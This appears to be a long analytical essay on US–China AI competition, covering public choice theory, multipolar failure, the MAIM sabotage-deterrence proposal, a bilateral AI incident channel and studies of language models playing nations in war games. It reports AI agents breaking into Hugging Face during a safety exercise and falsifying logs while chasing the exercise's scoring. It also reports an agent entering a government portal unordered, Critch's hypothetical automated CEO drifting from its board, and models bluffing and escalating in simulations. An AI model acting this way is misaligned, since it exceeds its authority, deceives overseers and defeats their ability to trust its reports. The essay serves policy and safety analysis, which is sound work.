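The political scientist Richard Hanania offers a general explanation of such inconsistency in *Public Choice Theory and the Illusion of Grand Strategy* (2021). Public choice theory applies economic reasoning to politics and assumes that officials and voters, like buyers and sellers, respond to their own incentives. Hanania argues that the United States has no grand strategy, meaning a coherent long-term plan, and that concentrated interests shape presidents' incentives instead. He thinks government contractors, the national security establishment and foreign governments have the most influence on foreign policy.

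These groups prevail because they have far more at stake than each person who bears the cost. Suppose a policy earns one company $10 billion and costs each of 330 million Americans $60. The total cost is almost $20 billion, about twice the company's gain, but the company will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting over $60.

Technology companies have used competition with China as an argument for what they wanted anyway. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he was to say that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a federal commission that urged the government in 2021 to spend far more on AI to stay ahead of China. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the commission. In March 2025 OpenAI told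 the White House that competition with China was a reason to override state AI laws and to let labs train models on copyrighted works.

None of this shows that the claim about China is false. Schmidt may have invested in AI because he believed it would decide the future. But it is suspicious that people use the same claim to support so many incompatible policies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that America would stay ahead by selling chips to China, while Anthropic, which makes models rather than chips, argued that America would stay ahead by not selling them.

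Public choice theory explains the reopening of chip sales well, since Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake and Huang had access to the president. It explains the October 2022 ban less well, because the ban hurt a few rich companies for a benefit spread over the whole country. Hanania could answer that the national security establishment wanted the ban. But if both the seller and the official who blocks the sale count as organised interests, the theory can explain either result afterwards. It needs an advance estimate of their strength, just as the unitary-actor model needs an advance ranking of outcomes.

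The events of September 2026 are also evidence against the simple view that AI companies decide American policy, because two of the most important ones asked for restraint and did not get it. A more careful version of that view could still be true, since chip makers and investors had much to gain from speed.

Organised interests exist on the other side too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven authors, two of them affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban that the paper argues is feasible. This is a reason to look closely at the paper's claim that opinion is moving towards a moratorium, though not to reject its algebra, which anyone can check.

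### What governments can make companies do

The case for treating the two states as the players is that governments can cut off the chips, electricity, buildings and foreign staff that a lab needs. An American rule in 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to some of its best customers. It also barred American citizens from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and many of those working there left their jobs within days.

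The Chinese government has disciplined its technology companies more harshly. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before what would have been the largest share offering in history. After DeepSeek's success, news organisations reported that some of its employees had to hand in their passports.

Labs can have a free hand because their governments allow it. In peacetime the American government let carmakers build what they liked, but in February 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars, and the factories turned to tanks and aircraft. The rivalry between Ford and General Motors in 1938 did not mean that America was unable to act as one.

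Carl Shulman, who helped write the original race model, argues that a handful of governments could stop the race if their leaders clearly understood that it would kill them. He points out that great powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than the death of their own entire populations, leaders included. He also thinks these governments are few enough to make a bargain.

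The argument shows only that the two governments could become the main actors, and it depends on leaders recognising the danger in time. By 1942, the attack on Pearl Harbor had already brought the United States into the war, whereas experts still disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is. Until governments decide that the stakes are high enough to take over, companies, cities and ministries will make most of the choices that determine the pace.

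### Competition without a culprit

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts less weight on who the players are. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever actor carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to eat elsewhere alone.

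Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, commented as tkgilbert that such processes are easier to understand through roles like producer and consumer than through particular firms. One should ask whether a market has monopolies or effective regulators before asking what any one company intends.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, faster than people can follow. Governments that regulate them strictly lose business to governments that don't. People enjoy cheap goods for years, but in the end the companies use up land, water and air that people need. Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed. Both versions end the same way.

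He treats the pressure to cut AI safety standards as a process of this kind, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind. This pressure has no goal, like the coefficients in Richardson's equations, but unlike them it works through decisions that one can describe.

Changing one lab may achieve little. Suppose eight labs could each build a dangerous system, and each independently holds back with probability 0.9. The chance that all eight hold back is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. Making one lab certain to hold back would raise this only to 48 per cent, while a common rule that increased every lab's probability to 0.99 would raise it to 92 per cent.

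The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story leaves out the decisions that matter. It doesn't explain who would choose to use up the air if each company's AI does what its shareholders want and no shareholder wants to die. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a lot, but it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds, and owners who are still in control could spend some of them on keeping people alive. If the AIs don't do what their owners want, that is a familiar problem, and explaining it doesn't require a new kind of process.

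Christiano also doubted that competition puts human values at a great disadvantage. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income, and one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the rate of reinvestment, the share falls by about 31 per cent.

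Critch answered that the outcome results from a failure of bargaining. In his example, a company's automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. The checks take time, and competitors have dropped theirs, so the board tells the machine to stop checking. It warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the checks, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law may even forbid one. Christiano replied that a machine that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of a badly aligned system.

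Critch is right that competition can produce an outcome that nobody values. In the game with C = 1.5, racing is each state's best reply to the other's racing, yet each gets 0.20 when both could have had 0.50. But Christiano's question is a good test of any claim that blames "the race". Anyone who claims that competition made a lab cut its safety testing should identify who shortened the tests, which rival they feared, and what would have happened if they had refused. The story in which competition ends humanity does less well on this test than the one in which it lowers safety standards, because the first requires people to keep giving in to competitive pressure long after they can see where it leads.

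### A slowdown agreed by two governments

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to stop their labs from training any model above a certain size for two years. If each country acts as a single agent, its labs will obey, and the agreement will last as long as each government prefers mutual restraint and trusts the other enough. Katzke and Futerman think checking compliance would be fairly easy, because a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that satellites can see and that civilian uses of AI do not require. They admit that checking would be harder if labs could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

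On this reading, the danger is that the governments' estimates change. If one side fell behind, it might secretly resume work, as the weaker state does in the Subversion case, or one side might consider sabotage. An American president could make the agreement more stable by selling China better chips, which would narrow the gap. But if the two sides ended up level and C was low, both would race.

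Public choice theory can help predict the exceptions in an American–Chinese agreement to limit AI. The leading labs might support a limit that preserved their lead over smaller competitors, while Nvidia would lose sales and ask for exemptions. The agreement would probably be stricter about systems that nobody yet sells than about products that already earn money. It could also collapse after an American election, even if China had kept every promise, because a new president might owe his victory to different donors.

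If competitive pressure matters more than who the competitors are, both governments could keep the agreement and still fail to slow AI down much. Investors and researchers would move to labs in other countries, or to methods that get more out of a model below the limit. Something similar happened after the American chip controls, when DeepSeek worked hard to train good models with the weaker chips it could get. A limit that names today's labs would not cover the labs that replace them. Controls on the most advanced chips would be harder to escape, because every lab needs them and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them.

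## Deterrence by sabotage of AI projects

A government that cannot persuade a rival to slow its AI development may try to stop it by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will do this, and that the expectation of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt is the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplied labs with training data.

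The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts from dangers that Katzke and Futerman also describe. A rival close to superintelligence might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else, so a threatened state will disable the project before it is finished. A government that foresees this has little reason to start the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a very good artificial researcher working around the clock. If the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

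### From spying to open attack

The proposal arranges the possible attacks on a ladder, from the least to the most violent:

1. Espionage, to find out what a rival's labs are doing.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes a project go wrong in ways that resemble ordinary faults.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

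Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a large advantage. Nobody can reliably protect a data centre above ground from the fastest missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

They also propose ways to keep the arrangement stable. Governments should explain in advance which acts would provoke which response, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would separate dangerous projects from data centres that only run chatbots, and AI inspectors might one day check a lab's code and report a verdict without revealing the code. Governments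 should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, because threats may not deter them.

Unlike Roussel and colleagues, who think self-interest could sustain a moratorium, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. They hope, however, that the standoff will eventually give way to a slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence whose benefits states have agreed to share.

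Deterrence by sabotage requires each state to reach a single judgement about when a rival has crossed the line, control the people who carry out attacks, control its own labs, and make promises that others believe.

### Can sabotage deter anyone?

Suppose a finished project is worth G to the state that starts it, a sabotaged one leaves it worse off by K, and q is the chance that sabotage succeeds. The state will start the project if:

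q < G / (G + K)

With invented values of 10 for G and 2 for K, sabotage deters the state only if q is above 0.83. Even if the rival has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the project, a 90 per cent chance of deciding to act and a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, q is only about 0.73, which is too low to deter the state.

*Refining MAIM* makes this objection in detail. It is an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published it and that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The essay distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. Sabotage of an AI project is denial, but it probably only delays the project, because developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model and computers spread across many sites are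 hard to destroy at once. Even Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that the essay's author attended, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace, though the author admits that this is a small sample.

A state can make up for weak sabotage by adding punishment. If it also threatens ports or power grids, K might rise to 10, and a q of 0.73 would be more than enough. But this involves the fifth rung of the ladder from the beginning, which greatly increases the danger of war.

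Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the target of sabotage may be able to deter it. In its 2018 nuclear strategy, the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, since China was only about six months behind when they wrote and could probably steal an American model.

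Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. They also think that a small gap today is poor evidence about the gap during a recursion. They blame the danger of escalation on the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states into sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM.

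The last point is fair, but the first concedes a lot. A threat that slows a rival's project and makes it more expensive can be worthwhile even if it doesn't deter the rival. If both sides suffer similar delays, their positions in the race barely change.

### Who decides that a rival has crossed the line?

The automation of AI research is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because it happens gradually. The MIRI essay points out that a lab can advance in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. A model trained to write ordinary software may turn out to be good at AI research, and developers can improve it considerably after training. Developers often cannot predict a model's abilities, and a foreign government knows less than they do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the MIRI essay objects that a state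 needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors verified a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system is dangerous before it does harm.

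Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear enough line, and that such research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic they reply to, thinks it could take days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons after a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested exactly how severe the attack would have to be.

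Vague threats clearly can deter, but the example is weaker than it looks because everyone notices when a country's electricity fails. When a lab leaves a little more of its research to AI each month, no single event is as noticeable, so officials in the same government may disagree about whether anything has happened.

Their disagreement matters because an attack is itself dangerous. Suppose the rival's project has a probability r of giving it dominance, which would cost the threatened state D. An attack would stop the project with probability s, but would start a war with probability w, at a cost of W. Attacking makes sense only if:

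r · s · D > w · W

If dominance and war are equally bad, and s is 0.5 and w is 0.1, then the state should attack when r is above 0.2. An intelligence service that puts r at 0.4 will recommend an attack, and a foreign ministry that puts it at 0.1 will oppose one, even if they have the same goals.

A president with a clear chain of command can settle such an argument by choosing between the two estimates. But deterrence also requires the rival to predict that choice months earlier, before it invests in the project. In July 1914, German leaders could not predict what Britain would do because the British cabinet had not decided. In this respect, MAIM requires something close to a unitary state, with one stable belief about what counts as a mortal threat.

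The MIRI essay's solution would reduce this need. The essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how many chips a building contains. But such a line would also delay many harmless and valuable uses of AI.

### Control over spies and over labs

A chain of command is enough for the attacks themselves. Hackers and officers do not have to share their president's aims if they attack only when ordered and stop when told. The events of 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, showed that even disciplined armies sometimes fail to do this. Covert sabotage is harder to control than an air force because it may depend on bribed or blackmailed employees inside a foreign lab, who are outside any military chain of command.

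Governments have much less control over their AI labs than they had over nuclear weapons programs. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI and may give too little weight to the national interest. If a company decides to automate its research, a threat that deters only the government will not stop the company.

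With the earlier numbers, the government and the company can want different things. Suppose the company would lose only its data centres if the project failed, so K is 2 for its owners, but the whole country would suffer the punishment, so K is 10 for the government. If the chance of successful sabotage is 0.73, the government wants to stop, but the company wants to continue because most of the danger falls on other people.

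The government needs to know what the lab is doing and have the power to stop it, as it would with a factory that handled plutonium, but it does not need to change what the company wants. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has to become a unitary actor to do this. The government must also be willing to use its power, and the MIRI essay suggests one reason it might not be. Officials may let companies continue because they fear that any interference would take away their country's chance of winning.

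### Promises that outlast a government

A state that expects sabotage whether or not it limits its AI projects has no reason to limit them. For deterrence to work, each government must therefore convince the other that it will sabotage the other's projects if they cross the line and leave them alone if they don't.

The threat of sabotage may be easier to explain than the decision to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little encouragement to spy on foreign AI labs and prepare attacks on them, since this is already their job. The argument fits Allison's Model II, in which organisations keep doing what they have always done. It makes the preparation of sabotage credible without assuming that the state has a single mind, but it does not explain the decision to attack, which would still belong to the leaders.

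Restraint is harder to promise. Wildeford and Delaney describe two opposite policies for an American government. It could accept that its AI projects will remain vulnerable and negotiate a slowdown with China, or it could fortify them, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation against any sabotage. They warn that domestic opponents could portray the first policy as giving in to blackmail. One president might therefore accept inspections and the next expel the inspectors. A chain of command does not solve this problem, because the new president inherits that chain intact. The promise depends on the state's preferences surviving an election, yet American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times even under one president.

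When more states are willing to sabotage AI projects, a dangerous project is more likely to be stopped, but a harmless one is also more likely to be attacked by mistake. Suppose each rival has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous project and a 2 per cent chance each year of mistakenly attacking a harmless one. With five rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one stops the dangerous project rises to 97 per cent, and the chance of a mistaken attack to about 10 per cent a year. Each rival would also prefer that another took the risk of attacking, much as the allied groups in Congo would like their allies to do more of the fighting.

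The rivals would also have different reasons to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models. They present this as a general danger of the AI race that their measures would reduce. But an agreement between the United States and China on what counts as a dangerous project would not bind Russia, and it might alarm Russian leaders if it allowed the two countries to build superintelligence together.

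### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents entered systems that nobody had told them to enter. In June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health data. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions both cases as examples of what the US and Chinese governments might have to report to each other.

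Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on the 16th. OpenAI established only on the 20th that its own AI agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. If the target had been a Chinese lab, American officials could truthfully have denied ordering the attack, but for more than a week after it began they could not have said who carried it out.

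A Chinese investigator would have had little evidence of who was responsible. Traces of an OpenAI model would not have shown who was using it, because the company has customers all over the world, and the falsified logs would have looked like the work of an intelligence service. The motive would have been more revealing, because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the AI agents seemed mainly focused on how the exercise was scored, which is an unlikely aim for a spy. But METR had OpenAI's cooperation, and a foreign victim would have had to ask OpenAI, the suspect, for the same evidence.

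Wildeford and Delaney had predicted something like this, arguing that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods and that an attack by AI systems with no clear operator might make attribution impossible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution. Nuclear deterrence requires the victim to know whom to retaliate against, whereas sabotage works by prevention. A lab that expects someone to ruin its project has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it.

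Their reply holds for denial but fails for the ladder. They write that early attacks can serve as a message that a rival has crossed a line. A message is useless if the recipient doesn't know who sent it, and covert sabotage that passes for an ordinary fault may not look like a message. An accident can also be mistaken for one. If a company's AI agent accidentally enters a Chinese lab's network while Beijing is worried about American sabotage, Chinese leaders may think that the United States has begun to climb the ladder. Kennedy's advisers made the same mistake when they assumed that Moscow had ordered the shooting down of the U-2.

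### What an incident channel could do

The American and Chinese governments had been discussing an emergency line for AI since 2023. At the first attempt, a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, alarmed both governments.

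On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he kept chip controls out of the proposal. Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is Trump's preferred abbreviation for super intelligence). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term. But the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "AI incidents". The difference is probably only in vocabulary, though the two governments will need to agree on what counts as an incident before they can use the channel.

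By mid-November they had not published one. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement would not have prevented the intrusions of June and July, which did not involve armed forces.

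A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents warrant a warning. Triolo thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would probably trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

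How much would a warning reassure the other side? Suppose Chinese officials discover an intrusion by an American AI agent and think there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered it. If it was an accident, the American government will report it within a few days with a probability of 60 per cent, since it may not find out in time. If Washington ordered the attack, it will pretend that it was an accident with a probability of 30 per cent. After a report, the probability of a deliberate attack is:

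(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.18

If no report comes, the suspicion rises to 43 per cent. Suppose a strict reporting law increases the chance that Washington reports a real accident to 95 per cent. A report then lowers the suspicion to 12 per cent, but silence raises it to 86 per cent. The more reliably Washington reports accidents, the more suspicion a single unreported accident creates.

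A warning is most useful when it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a government that had ordered a secret attack would be unlikely to draw attention to it. In the Hugging Face case, such an early warning was impossible because the victim knew about the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own AI agents. The companies' ability to monitor their own systems therefore matters at least as much as the telephone line between the capitals.

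The companies may not want to share what they find, because a convincing account of an accident would reveal how a lab tests its models. Triolo says the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. The Chinese government could suspect that an American request for details about testing was espionage, the lowest rung of the ladder. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Commerce Department wants to keep technology from China, while the treasury secretary wants to exchange testing methods with it. Each can have good reasons, but the Chinese government has to decide which of them to believe.

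MAIM and the channel also work against each other. If both governments practised covert sabotage, "one of our companies had an accident" would be the obvious cover story. Suppose Chinese officials came to expect sabotage and put the initial chance of a deliberate attack at 60 per cent. With the original reporting rates, an American report of an accident would lower that estimate only to 43 per cent, so even a true report would leave them more suspicious than they were at the start of the first example.

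## Simulated crises in which each state is one language model

Researchers can simulate an international crisis by having language models play the countries, and can rerun it as often as they like to see whether the outcome changes. They couldn't do this with a real crisis, such as one that began when an American AI agent broke into a Chinese lab, and nobody knows how the two governments would react to that. A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the simulation, a program gives the model a country to lead, the country's goals, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available moves. After the model and the other players choose their moves, the program works out the results and starts the next turn.

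This set-up builds in the unitary-actor model. Each country has one player with one set of instructions and one memory, and the program normally carries out whatever the player orders. The simulation has no ministers who could resign or ministries that could hold back a telegram.

People use the results of these simulations to answer three questions that are easy to confuse: how a language model would behave as a government's adviser, how a single player with goals behaves in a crisis, and how real states behave.

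### Eight nations for fourteen days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight nations named after colours. Each description gives the nation's aims and past quarrels, and rates its aggression and willingness to use force. Red is a superpower that regards Pink as a renegade province, and Orange wants more territory. Purple promotes the prosperity of its "member states", and White has recently left it, so Purple resembles the European Union. According to Wendt, the European Union lacks the central authority that a single agent needs.

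In each game, one language model played all eight nations. Each player was instructed that it made both foreign policy and military decisions for its nation. Every day for fourteen days, it wrote private reasoning, chose up to three actions from a list that ran from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and could send any number of messages. A separate language model then summarised the consequences for everyone. Rivera and colleagues ran ten games with each of five models in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither.

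They sorted the 27 possible actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level x a score of:

2ˣ − 4

An act of de-escalation scores −2, a status quo action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. A nation's escalation score for the day is the sum of its actions' scores, so thirty acts of de-escalation would offset one nuclear strike.

The averages for the scenario without an initial attack were:

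| Model | Violent acts per game | Nuclear acts per game | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In one simulation, it ended its reasons for a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

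None of the models de-escalated significantly in any scenario, and all of them built up their armies. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 (156 per cent, although the paper gives 256). Some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, in ways Rivera and colleagues could not predict. They suspect that the models' training data contained more about how crises escalate than about how they calm down, but they did not test this.

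The escalation score is a rough measure. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score in the table, although its nations committed six violent acts per game and GPT-4's committed none. GPT-4's nations took about three times as many actions, and their many small provocations added more to the score than Llama-2-Chat's few violent acts did.

The wording of the options may also have encouraged the arms race. The list included a warning that disarmament might weaken a player's deterrence, but no drawback to increasing military capacities.

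Rivera and colleagues also ran games without the national goals in the instructions for three of the models. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of them, and the military build-up looked much the same, but GPT-3.5 committed significantly fewer violent and nuclear acts. The stated goals therefore seem to have contributed to GPT-3.5's violence, while the arming continued without them, as expected under an action–reaction model. But the players were still given the history of their quarrels, and a language model told only that it runs a country may act as if countries want security.

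The companies have long since replaced all five models, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds directly on the design, using different scenarios, actions and models.

### Threats and bluffs in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play out a nuclear crisis between two states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Their leaders are President Alpha, who is young, intellectual and afraid of looking weak, and Premier Beta, who is cunning and dramatic.

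Each turn, a player assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move, called the signal, and secretly chose its real move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

By Payne's count, players used tactical nuclear weapons (those aimed at military targets) in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic attacks in 76 per cent. The first figure may be too high because it includes every move from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher moves are threats against the enemy's homeland. No player chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

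The models differed in how they bluffed. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake. But when it chose a nuclear demonstration, a direct nuclear threat or a limited strike, it had announced something milder 70 per cent of the time. Gemini's moves matched its signals half the time. GPT-5.2's moves matched its signals in three quarters of its turns. In the rest, it did less than it had threatened more often than it did more.

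GPT-5.2 was less restrained in games with a deadline. It lost all four games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for eighteen turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, after Gemini had treated its warnings as a bluff.

Threats rarely worked. After 268 moves at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

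Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two because of a rule that simulates accidents. The program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level move with one that was one to three steps higher, and only the player who made the move learned that the change was accidental. In the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic points out that one of these accidents raised the move by three steps, and that both games ended immediately.

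Only the accident rule makes Payne's states not quite unitary, because it allows actions that the leader did not order. Soviet officers likewise shot down a U-2 over Cuba in 1962 without Khrushchev's order. Khrushchev and Kennedy then had a day to settle the crisis, whereas the state played by GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain the accident.

### Rules that reward escalation

*I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI after experiments like Payne's. Much of the models' escalation may come from the game's rules, because the player who chose the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game.

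A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose a player on step a of the ladder faces an opponent on step b, and its payoff is the territory it gains:

k(a − b)

Every step up adds k, whatever the opponent does, so the player should climb as high as it can. A leader who also cared about the destruction caused by both sides would have a payoff more like:

k(a − b) − c(a + b)

Every step up now adds k − c. If c is greater than k, the leader should stay as low as possible. In Payne's game, fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for civilian deaths.

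The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the players were told that they would certainly be destroyed unless they struck first, and in another that their allies would defect if they backed down. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) concludes that the findings can't be extrapolated to the real world because the scenarios were so extreme. But the rules did not fully determine how the models played. The players saw the options only as verbal descriptions, and GPT-5.2 held back for whole games even though this made it lose.

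Payne overstates how much of the strategy came from the models themselves. The game required a signal and a move separately, which made bluffing easy to think of. Gemini described its own style as "intuitive with bravado". Payne takes this as a sign that it was deliberately cultivating a reputation for unpredictability, but the phrase comes from its briefing on Premier Beta. The differences between the models are better evidence that some of the strategy was their own, because each model played both leaders and Payne found that its habits persisted on either side.

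### Officials inside the state

Real leaders have advisers who disagree. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of human experts with teams simulated by a language model. The 214 human experts had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia, and worked in 48 teams. The teams played American officials advising the president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then killed some of the Chinese crew by mistake, and the teams had to plan a response to China's reaction.

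Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same briefing and had each model write the discussion of a six-person team before choosing its actions. Both the human and the simulated teams responded differently depending on whether China wanted to escalate, and neither paid much attention to the weapon's accuracy. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5's teams chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4's teams matched the human teams on 10 and GPT-4o's on 9. With only 48 human teams, a test can easily miss a real difference, so these counts may overstate the agreement.

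The simulated teams were more likely than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. After the accident, all three models were more likely to increase weapons production. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

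In the simulated discussions, the officials made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". When they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly.

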